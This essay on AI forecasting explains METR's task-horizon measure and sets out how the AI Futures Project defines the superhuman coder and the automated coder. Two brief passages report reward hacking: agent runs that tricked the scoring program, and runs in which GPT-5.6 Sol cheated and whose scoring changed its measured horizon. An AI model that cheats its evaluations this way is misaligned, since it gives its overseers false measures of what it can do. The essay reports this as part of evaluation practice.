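# Superhuman coding: how forecasters define it and what task horizon would mark it

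## What a task horizon measures

A task horizon, or time horizon, is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave the measure its present form in March 2025. Nearly all published values are for software work.

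Task horizon matters most to forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research. They want to know when AI systems will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company, a milestone they call the superhuman coder or, in a weaker version, the automated coder. Many of them use task horizon to predict when this will happen, reasoning that once systems can handle tasks of a certain length, they can handle the whole job. Some think the required length is about a month of human work, while others think it is more than a century.

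Task horizons measure AI ability in human working time because ordinary tests cannot track AI progress for long. A benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) starts out too hard for nearly every system and soon becomes too easy, and its scores cannot be compared with those on the harder test that replaces it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test is both easy enough to measure a 2019 model and hard enough to challenge a 2025 one. Human working time puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on one scale. Task length also tracks a weakness of AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that they seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

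A forerunner of the task horizon is the "effective horizon length" that the researcher Ajeya Cotra used in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI. It is roughly how long a system has to work before anyone can tell whether a change to it has made it better or worse. Richard Ngo later proposed grading AI systems by how much time the human experts they are compared with get for each task, so that a "one-hour" system would match experts who have an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the present measure, credits Ngo with the proposal and cites Cotra for a similar concept.

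### From timed humans to a curve

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. The remaining 66 were single steps of a programmer's work, lasting one to 30 seconds. In one of the shortest tasks, the system has to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular-dynamics simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold improvement. A program scores every task.

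METR counts work as a single task only if its parts are so connected that many workers couldn't simply divide it among themselves. This rule matters a good deal for horizons of months and years. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

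METR then hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks from the same kind of instructions as the AI gets. The paper draws on more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human timing.

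In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticises this step in particular, calling the sample of people exceedingly small and biased, drawn from the researchers' own peers. The criticism has some merit. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, one of the paper's main authors at METR concedes that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired, and that counting failed human attempts as evidence of longer tasks would increase the estimated lengths. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would increase them by about 25%. The author argues that timing errors hardly affect the estimated rate of progress because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. This defence works less well for a required horizon than for a growth rate, because a required horizon is an absolute length, and any error in METR's hours carries over to a forecast of "one month".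 Still, a 25% error is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, which runs from a month to a century, a factor of about 1,200.

METR then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, edit files and see the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current figures, describes six runs. Every run ends as a pass or a fail. Where a task gives a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at a human level, which on the RE-Bench problems is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program without doing the work.

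Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the last step is to fit a smooth curve to the fall. The curve is a logistic one, an S-shape, in the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log2 h50 − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and p is the predicted chance that the agent completes it. The agent's 50% horizon is h50, and b sets how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h50 and b that best match the agent's record of passes and failures. When t equals h50, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half.

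A hypothetical agent has h50 = 10 hours and b = 0.6. A 40-hour task is two doublings longer than 10 hours, so the difference of the logarithms is −2 and p = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. A 2.5-hour task is two doublings shorter than 10 hours, and p is about 77%. The agent's 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is almost exactly two hours. That is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

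A 50% chance on the curve can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks of similar length that it always fails. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% standard is also somewhat stricter than it sounds, since only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, although according to METR's note people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

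The formula makes the strong assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a curve for difficulty against human time that could bend. The curve stayed close to a straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly harder for the AI than a two-minute one. A rise in horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. This is a modest correction to the published figures, but a more serious concern for anyone extrapolating to months or years, because nobody has yet checked how the relation behaves at those lengths.

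### Labour replaced, not running time

A task horizon is the amount of continuous human labour that an AI system can replace at a stated success rate. A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 16 hours, though people often take it to mean that the AI can work unattended for that long. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent with a one-week horizon could therefore finish a week of human work in an afternoon. Running for a week on a problem that a person would solve in an hour would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

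Task horizons given in weeks, months or years count working time rather than calendar time. A work week is 40 hours. A work month is about 160 to 167 hours (METR uses 167), compared with about 730 hours in a calendar month. A work year is about 2,000 hours, and a work century is about 200,000.

Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR's note reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. For software tasks, METR's hours are the time a competent newcomer to the code, such as a freelance contractor, would need. Someone who already knows the code would need less time.

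### Where measurement stands

Kwa and colleagues put the best horizon in 2019, GPT-2's, at two seconds. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. Across models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They suspected that the pace had increased in 2024.

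Since then, systems have become too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it cannot. When an agent solves many of the hardest tasks, its successes still set a minimum for its horizon, but there is little evidence of how much longer it might be. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The new estimate made her think that forecast was much too conservative. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) declined to take the specific number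 literally, because the suite has few long tasks and the times humans need for them are more often guesses.

METR had tried to prevent this problem by releasing an enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The new suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated too. The 31 tasks include those between 8 and 16 hours, so even fewer are longer than 16 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

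Mythos Preview's horizon is several times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Ramez Naam puts it at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, but he read that from a logarithmic axis on METR's chart and could easily be off by an hour. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite is exhausted only at 50%, and that anyone who demands 80% or 95% will find plenty of room left in it. He is right that the suite still contains many tasks longer than Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, but his argument is weakened because the 80% figure depends partly on results on the longest tasks. METR fits one curve with two parameters to all of an agent's results, so those results help set where the curve crosses 80%. The METR note gives an example in which an agent gets better at very hard tasks and its 80% horizon falls because the fitted curve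 has become flatter.

Cheating makes measurements at the top of the scale even less certain. In June 2026 METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and it did not regard them as robust. The suite has so few long tasks that rescoring a handful of long runs can greatly change the task length at which the success curve crosses 50%.

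Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that by its estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is the right starting point, a work month is two doublings away, a work year between five and six, and a century of work about twelve.

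Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies' in-house figures are also lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

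Longer tasks can make longer horizons measurable, but they will not by themselves settle what a very long horizon would mean. The tasks behind METR's published horizons are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. METR's January note describes two things a three-year horizon might mean. The AI might be able to stand in for a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project with no feedback. According to the note, there was no right answer as to which it meant, because METR had no tasks at the time that involved going back and forth with a human.

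## Definitions of a superhuman coder and an automated coder

The task horizon needed to automate coding depends on what counts as automating it. Many published estimates refer to one of two milestones from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The group's original milestone was the superhuman coder. In December 2025 it switched to a less demanding one, the automated coder.

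### The superhuman coder, clause by clause

A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) specify that the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system must also be able to do such tasks in any of the human researchers' areas of expertise.

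"Coding tasks" include implementing experiments but not choosing them. The companion piece *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the software side of AI research into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means coming up with ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply, while implementation means coding up, running and monitoring the experiments. A superhuman coder has to match the best humans only at implementation, but this involves much more than writing code, including noticing that a training run has gone wrong and finding out why.

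Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master implementation first because there is plenty of human-written code to learn from and code is easier to check than a research decision. Lifland and Jurkovic think the first superhuman coder will have at least as much research taste (skill at choosing experiments) as the median researcher at a frontier company, but their definition doesn't require any. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already match, or nearly match, the best human researchers at the whole job.

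The expertise clause makes "the company's best engineer" a more demanding standard than it sounds. An engineer who excels at writing code for graphics chips may be mediocre at building data pipelines. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the system must be diverse enough to outpace other top coders with complementary skills too, so in effect it is compared with whichever employee is best at each kind of task.

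The definition leaves unclear how badly a superhuman coder may do on its worst tasks. The short version covers "any coding tasks", while the full one asks for a speed "on average". A contributor to an online discussion, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, takes the strict view that a superhuman coder has to beat all research engineers at all pure engineering tasks, including the ones that hold up everything else. An average is looser, but how much looser depends on how one calculates it. Suppose ten tasks would each take the best engineer ten hours, and an agent does nine of them 100 times as fast and the last one at human speed. The mean of its ten speed ratios is about 90, three times what the definition requires. But the agent needs 10.9 hours for work that takes the engineer 100, so it is only nine times as fast overall. Lifland and Jurkovic do not specify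 which average they mean. For a company that needs all ten tasks done, total time is the sensible measure, and it comes close to the strict reading because a few slow tasks take up most of the time.

Speed here means time per task. An agent that writes 100 times as fast as a person might finish no sooner if it throws away most of what it writes, while one that writes only ten times as fast could qualify if it took a more direct route. At 30 times the speed of the best engineer, an agent finishes that engineer's 40-hour week of work in 80 minutes. This is hard to achieve on tasks that involve waiting. If compiling code takes two hours of a 30-hour task, the agent can't finish in one hour unless it finds a way around the wait. Lifland and Jurkovic mention compiling as a bottleneck but think engineers can probably work around it.

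Without the 5% clause, a company could meet the definition with a system that used so much compute that none was left for research. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5% because it is roughly the share of compute they expected companies to be using for automated research labour by the time a superhuman coder arrived. They took this from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario. Dean projects that the share will rise from 1% in 2024 to 6% in 2027 and then level off. AI engineers need compute for the experiments they code, so beyond some point, running more of them leaves a company too little compute to test its ideas. He expects experiments to take up 35% of compute by late 2027, about six times as much as the agents.

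Setting a price as a share of compute, here 5%, is odd because the sum grows with the company's budget. Lifland and Jurkovic also describe the requirement as doing tasks 30 times more cheaply than the best human researchers. The two versions are equivalent only for a particular combination of compute budget and payroll. If a company doubles its compute budget and keeps the same staff, it can meet the 5% version with agents that cost twice as much.

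### What 30 times 30 comes to

Consider a laboratory with 500 research engineers. Thirty times as many agents is 15,000. Each works 30 times as fast as the laboratory's best engineer, so on paper the agents are worth 15,000 × 30 = 450,000 copies of that engineer, or 900 for every engineer now on the staff. (Kokotajlo and Lifland count agents against human researchers instead of research engineers, so a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 agents under their wording.)

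Dean projects that a leading company will spend $100 billion on compute in 2027. Dividing 5% of that, or $5 billion, among 450,000 best-engineer equivalents gives a cost of about $11,000 for a year of a top engineer's work. Large technology companies have long offered entry-level engineers six-figure salaries, according to Fortune (2026).

The figure of 450,000 overstates what the laboratory would gain, because extra workers are not equivalent to extra speed. A worker who is 30 times as fast finishes any task in a thirtieth of the time, but 30 workers at ordinary speed can do that only if the task splits into 30 independent parts. Much of programming, especially debugging, does not split this way. Members of large teams also spend time keeping track of each other's changes.

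In the AI Futures Project's later model, introduced in the next part of this section, multiplying parallel coding labour speeds up coding by roughly the square root of the multiple. If that rule applies to the extra agents alone, having 30 times as many speeds up coding by a factor of about 5.5. Multiplied by the 30-fold speed of each agent, this gives about 164, well below 900. Kokotajlo and Lifland had settled on a rough figure that was lower still: "Let's say it's sped up about 100x." They reasoned that coding would go at least 30 times as fast by definition, and faster again because there would be more agents than engineers and every agent would be as good as the best engineer, not the average one.

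With a fixed number of chips, a company must also trade the number of copies against their speed. In Dean's example, 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model, each producing 45 tokens (word fragments) a second. The same chips could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would drop from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Faster copies therefore mean less total labour, and the definition sets a minimum for both the number of copies and their speed. Dean projects that in early 2027 a leading company will run about 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, using the 6% of its compute that it devotes to research automation. That is 20 times the number of agents that a laboratory with 500 engineers would need under the definition.

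A hundredfold speed-up in coding would speed up research by much less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding took up half of each research cycle, eliminating it would only double the speed of the cycle. Kokotajlo and Lifland add up several kinds of gain and estimate a fivefold speed-up, meaning that the company would make as much algorithmic progress in one week as it otherwise would in five. Jurkovic's median estimate was 5.5 and Lifland's was 8.5, and their 80% ranges together run from 2 to 40. In their main case, human scientists would still direct the work, each managing a large team of agents.

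### The automated coder

An automated coder can do all of an AI company's coding and replace its entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes this precise with a thought experiment in which the system goes back to the present day (December 2025), where the company has no human coders and lets the system use 5% of its compute. The system is an automated coder if the company then progresses as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI.

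The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later gave a second wording, defining the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The August 2026 update by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead uses almost the same wording but refers specifically to the leading AI company.

Both wordings compare a company that has AI and no coders with one that has coders and no AI. A real company can have both, and engineers and AI together might produce more than either alone. A company with an automated coder could therefore still employ hundreds of engineers, so mass layoffs would be a poor test of whether the milestone had been reached.

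The two wordings can still give different answers. A company might replace its engineers with AI that did 95% as much work for much less money, or it might keep them for fear of losing people who could check the AI's work. The thought experiment ignores both considerations and compares only how fast the work goes. It also uses the human staff as of December 2025, whereas the layoff test uses whatever engineers the company has at the time. Suppose the 2025 staff produced 100 units of work without AI, but by 2028, after years of letting AI write the code, the same people would manage only 70 without it. An AI that produced 80 units alone would pass the layoff test and fail the thought experiment. The thought experiment is the better definition for forecasting because its standard doesn't change over time. The layoff wording is easier to grasp, and is harmless if readers remember that it is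 a paraphrase.

| | Superhuman coder (April 2025) | Automated coder, productivity wording (December 2025) | Automated coder, layoff wording (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All coding tasks in AI research, in every researcher's field; no choice of experiments | All of the company's coding work | All software engineering at the company |
| Reference human | The company's best engineer | The whole coding staff of December 2025, working without AI | The software engineers the company has at the time, working without AI |
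| Autonomy | Agents complete the tasks; human scientists may choose them | No human coders remain | No human software engineers remain |
| Speed | 30 times the best engineer's, per task, with 30 times as many agents as engineers | The project keeps the pace it would have with human coders alone | No stated speed; the company must prefer AI alone to engineers alone |
| Cost | 5% of the company's compute | 5% of the company's compute | No stated limit; the company weighs the cost itself |

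For the laboratory with 500 engineers, an automated coder has to do the work of those 500 people, while a superhuman coder nominally has to do the work of 450,000, each as good as the best of the 500. The definition of an automated coder also sets no minimum speed per agent, so many slow agents or a few fast ones would qualify, as long as the work as a whole kept pace.

The AI Futures Project says briefly that it made the change because the automated coder has a weaker efficiency requirement. The structure of its new model suggests why that was enough. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland attached a single speed-up to each milestone, so the superhuman coder had to be fast and cheap for its multiplier of five to make sense. The December model instead calculates the speed-up continuously from the amount of coding labour, the compute available for experiments and the quality of research taste.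 The milestone therefore only has to mark when human coders are no longer necessary, and the model can track later gains in speed and cost separately. The group made the same change to its next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. In April 2025 that system had to be 30 times as fast as the best researchers and 30 times as numerous as the human staff. In December it only had to be an automated coder with the research taste of a company where everyone is as good as the top researcher.

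Forecasts for an automated coder are not comparable with earlier ones for a superhuman coder, because an automated coder is an easier milestone to reach. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared. A year later, in April 2026, he moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both medians fall in 2028, but the second probably implies a later date for a superhuman coder than the first, because a superhuman coder must arrive at the same time as an automated coder or later.

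The required horizons are easier to compare than the dates. Lifland and Jurkovic made their estimate in two steps. They first asked what horizon a system would need to do as good a job as all the company's programmers combined, setting aside the 30-fold requirements, and then added time for it to become fast and cheap enough. The system in the first step is close to an automated coder, so estimates of the horizon for a superhuman coder are directly relevant to an automated coder too. The requirements for an automated coder are a little looser, because it could be worse than the best engineer on the hardest projects and compensate by doing more of the other work, unless that work depended on those projects.

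### Large uplift without an automated coder

Uplift is how much more work people get done with AI than without it. A company whose engineers work ten times as fast with AI may not have an automated coder, or anything close to one, as a small example shows.

At an imaginary laboratory, each project takes 100 hours of engineering without AI. AI now does 90 of those hours' work in almost no time, and engineers do the remaining ten, which might involve finding out why a model trained on thousands of chips is slightly worse than it should be. Each project therefore takes ten hours, a tenfold uplift. The laboratory could still complete projects without AI, at 100 hours each, but it couldn't complete any without its engineers. It would rather keep the engineers than the AI, so it does not have an automated coder. The same would be true if AI did 99 of the 100 hours and uplift rose to a hundredfold.

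At a second laboratory, AI can complete every project without help, at 1.1 times the pace of the engineers working without AI. The engineers have found no good way to work with it, so they and the AI take separate projects, and their combined output is 2.1 times what the engineers produced before. This laboratory has an automated coder, even though its uplift is far smaller than the first laboratory's.

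| Output per month (engineers without AI = 1) | Engineers with AI | AI alone | Automated coder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 10 | 0 | No |
| Second laboratory | 2.1 | 1.1 | Yes |

A reader of the August 2026 update raised the same difficulty in the comments. The AI Futures Project had begun to use the speed-up from AI to estimate when a company would be willing to dismiss its programmers, and the reader objected that any multiple of zero is still zero. On this view, evidence that AI was working independently of human coders should count for much more than evidence that it was speeding them up. Someone defended the method in a reply, arguing that the transition is continuous. They said AI is already taking over more and more of the coding and will continue until it can do all of it, so a growing speed-up shows how close AI is to working alone.

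The reply is reasonable if the work left to humans is a harder version of what AI already does. Then the ten hours at the first laboratory would shrink to five, then to one, and AI would begin to complete some whole projects unaided well before the hours reached zero. The reply is weaker if the remaining work is of a different kind. GPT-5's uneven record on METR's tasks shows that a system can be dependable at some work and useless at other work of the same length. Newer models perform much better than GPT-5, which favours the reply. But a company that wants to know whether it has an automated coder would learn more from a month of projects done without engineers than from any measurement of uplift.

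### Who directs the work once the engineers have gone

The commenter's second objection was to the layoff test. A programmer who plans a component, prepares a code repository and has AI fill in the component is doing something quite different from a manager who asks AI to make the system do something and leaves all the planning to it. Managers who understand code may well be able to work in the second way soon, but the commenter asked how a company without coders would get such managers.

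An AI company already has people who can give an automated coder feedback. The automated coder replaces the coding staff but not the researchers, who generally know how to program. The researchers still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, which neither milestone requires AI to do. In METR's terms, an automated coder's horizon is closer to that of a worker who gets the usual feedback from a manager than to that of one who works for years with none.

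The objection does expose a loophole in the layoff wording. Suppose the laboratory dismisses its 500 engineers, and 200 researchers then spend half of every week reviewing AI-written code, untangling failed runs and breaking requests into pieces the system can handle. The laboratory is still using the equivalent of 100 full-time people to do software engineering, but under the layoff wording it could call its system an automated coder. The productivity wording handles this case better because it compares the pace of the whole project, and researchers who spend half their time on code have less time for research. A fair test would let researchers request code and judge the results, as they did when humans wrote it, but would count any additional time they spent on code as human coding.

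The same distinction between a job and its title applies to predictions about the profession. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, thought the title of software engineer could disappear by the end of the year. That could happen because companies no longer needed people to do the work, which would mean an automated coder existed, or just because they had renamed the job.

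The commenter's worry is more convincing over a longer period. People mostly learn to judge code by writing it, and a company that hired no coders for ten years might run short of researchers who could tell a correct program from one that only looked correct. That would give the company a reason to keep some engineers even after AI could replace them all, so the layoff test could be met later than the productivity test. Keeping those engineers would not show that AI was unable to do the coding.

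The commenter suggested looking for direct evidence of autonomy outside the AI companies. One could find small firms that had successfully shipped software and ask how much coding experience their employees had, or check whether hiring more people who don't code increases the amount of code a firm produces, and whether that effect is growing. The commenter thought the results could diverge from uplift in either direction. Programmers might stop getting faster while managers learned to take their requests straight to AI, or the best programmers might become more than 32 times as productive before any manager was ready to do without them. Success at small firms wouldn't show that AI could replace programmers at an AI company, since shipping a simple product is much easier than maintaining the code that trains a frontier model. But it would test whether AI can work without a programmer, as an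 automated coder is supposed to.

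## The view that about a month of human work is enough

METR supplied the best-known figure near a month. Kwa and colleagues wanted to estimate when AI systems could generate large economic value on their own and when they could cause a catastrophe. They needed a definite task length to extrapolate their trend to a date, and they chose a 50% horizon of one work month, or 167 hours, for two reasons.

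One reason comes from Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), which defines a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams and at most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-day AGI at developing new apps and running scientific experiments. For a one-month AGI, the tasks include founding a startup, supervising large projects, making new scientific discoveries and writing large software applications, such as a new operating system. Kwa and colleagues reasoned that a system with these abilities would clearly have great economic value.

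Their other reason is that new employees usually become useful after about a month, once they have learned enough about the company's code, tools and aims. An AI system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn this context in the same way, and then do work that depends on it. This matters for coding because METR measures tasks by how long a newcomer needs to do them. A job that takes an experienced engineer one week might take a newcomer four, three of them spent learning the code. A system with a one-month horizon would have an even chance of doing that job with no prior knowledge of the code.

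A one-month horizon also implies high success rates on shorter work. If b in METR's formula is 0.6, a system that completes half of all 167-hour tasks should complete about 78% of 40-hour tasks and 93% of eight-hour tasks. Ngo predicted that the first systems to beat experts given a certain amount of time would be "*way* better than any human" at tasks that take a hundredth of that time. By that rule, a one-month AGI would far outperform every human at tasks of about 100 minutes.

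### What METR's month was for

Neither of METR's reasons shows that a month is enough to automate a laboratory's coding. Ngo's standard is much more demanding than METR's because it covers most cognitive tasks, while METR's covers software and research. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a footnote. Ngo also requires a system to beat most experts. A 50% success rate is closer to matching them, because about half of the people who succeed at a task take longer than the length METR gives it.

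Ngo's experts also have only a month. In that time, one expert working alone could write a small, basic operating system. An AI that wrote a better one would meet Ngo's standard for that task, but might still be unable to write one that takes a large team years. Ngo thought a system would need to reach one year before it beat humans at "basically everything".

The argument from new employees is weak for a similar reason. In the source that Kwa and colleagues cite, onboarding lasts from a few weeks to more than a year, and they add that employees often start to be useful midway through it. A month is therefore towards the short end. An employee who has just become useful is also far from matching the company's best engineer, let alone its whole coding staff.

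These objections apply only to borrowing METR's figure as a threshold for superhuman coding. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* treats METR's month as a mark for economically transformative AI and the superhuman coder as a higher standard, which the group expected to require a longer horizon. Kwa and colleagues thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research and development once horizons reached tens of hours, well before a month, but a company can automate that much and still need its engineers.

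### Jurkovic's estimate

In his forecast with Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours (two work years). Lifland's median was ten years. Jurkovic also co-wrote METR's paper, so his estimate and METR's mark are not fully independent.

The median follows from the two ends of the interval. Lifland and Jurkovic used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the required horizon follows a bell curve. A bell curve is symmetric, so its median lies halfway between the logarithms of the two bounds. Converting back to hours gives the geometric mean:

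median = √(16 × 4,000) ≈ 253 hours

The median is about 1.5 work months, which is about 16 times the lower bound and one-sixteenth of the upper bound. The ordinary average of the bounds is 2,008 hours, or a full work year.

The interval also determines how likely Jurkovic thought other thresholds were. In a bell curve, the top of an 80% interval is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation here is ln(4,000 / 253) / 1.28, or about 2.15. The probability that a horizon of x hours is enough is then

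P(x) = Φ(ln(x / 253) / 2.15)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

| Horizon | Implied probability that it is enough |
|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 1% |
| One work week (40 hours) | 20% |
| One work month (167 hours) | 42% |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 83% |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 98% |

Jurkovic therefore thought it slightly more likely than not that a month would not be enough, and he put the chance that even a year would not be enough at 17%. His estimate supports "weeks to months" much better than exactly one month.

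Jurkovic's figure is also further from METR's than it looks, because METR's month is a horizon at 50% success, while his estimate went into a model of 80% horizons. With the usual fivefold gap between 50% and 80% horizons, a system with an 80% horizon of 253 hours would have a 50% horizon of roughly 1,265 hours, or seven to eight work months. Jurkovic doesn't mention a success rate in his written reasons, but he refers to METR's "current definition", which might mean 50%. If he had 50% in mind, using his estimate in the model made his requirement about five times as strict as he intended.

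He gave three brief reasons. One was that ten years seemed a sensible upper limit on the length of task a system would need to do, which fits the 2% chance his distribution leaves above that length. Another was that an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research and development with a little input from colleagues. This is plausible, but a company with that AI would have a large uplift without having an automated coder.

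His remaining reason was that the people METR hired had done surprisingly badly on METR's own measure.

### The horizon of a human engineer

Using the same method as for AI systems, Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of about 90 minutes for their baseliners, the people they paid to do the test tasks. The AI Futures Project puts it at one hour, "barely better" than the AI systems of the time. Jurkovic concluded that AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks by the time it reached a 90-minute horizon. If professional programmers can hold their jobs with a 90-minute horizon, a one-month horizon seems more than enough for superhuman coding.

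However, the baseliners had good reasons to stop early. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, so their horizon should have been about eight hours if they had used all that time. But the payment scheme rewarded success, and someone who was stuck could expect to earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving to another task. Some lacked the expertise for their task, and others stopped for reasons METR couldn't identify, possibly boredom or an interruption. Kwa and colleagues consider the 90-minute figure artificially low. The AI Futures Project agrees and attributes the result to people's unwillingness to spend months on fake tasks for limited pay.

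People also make better use of extra time than the AI systems in METR's study did. On the RE-Bench problems, the median human score rose from 0.12 after two hours to 0.66 after eight. Kwa and colleagues gave AI agents large allowances of text to read and write, but most agents stopped improving long before they reached the limit. More time would probably not have helped those agents succeed, whereas an engineer who fails a task after 90 minutes may well succeed the next day.

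Later events also count against taking the baseliner figure literally. OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the published version of METR's paper, and Claude Mythos Preview later reached more than ten times the baseliners' figure. Yet by OpenAI's own estimate, its agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person half a day or more. Jurkovic's own distribution implies only a 1% chance that 90 minutes is enough. His lower bound of 16 hours has not been properly tested, because it is for an 80% success rate, at which Mythos Preview's horizon is much shorter.

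A more modest version of the argument still holds. Engineers fail at tasks too, and companies cope by reassigning the work, allowing more time or changing the plan. It would be unreasonable to demand that an AI succeed at nearly every month-long task when the people it replaces don't. But this argument is about success rates and has little bearing on task length. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a person given x hours should have a horizon of about x hours. On that view, an engineer with two years for a project has a two-year horizon, and the horizon a laboratory needs depends on how long its coding projects are.

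### Building long projects from shorter tasks

The best argument that a month could be enough even for longer projects is that people complete them in stages. The AI Futures Project uses the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook into a global company over 20 years. He programmed the website, raised money and hired employees one stage at a time, with perhaps a vague idea of the long-term direction. When a plan failed, he reconsidered. He needed many ordinary skills and the ability to plan, remember, learn new skills and combine them, but no separate skill of working on a 20-year project. A system that had these abilities and could do a month's work at a time might be able to work on a project for years.

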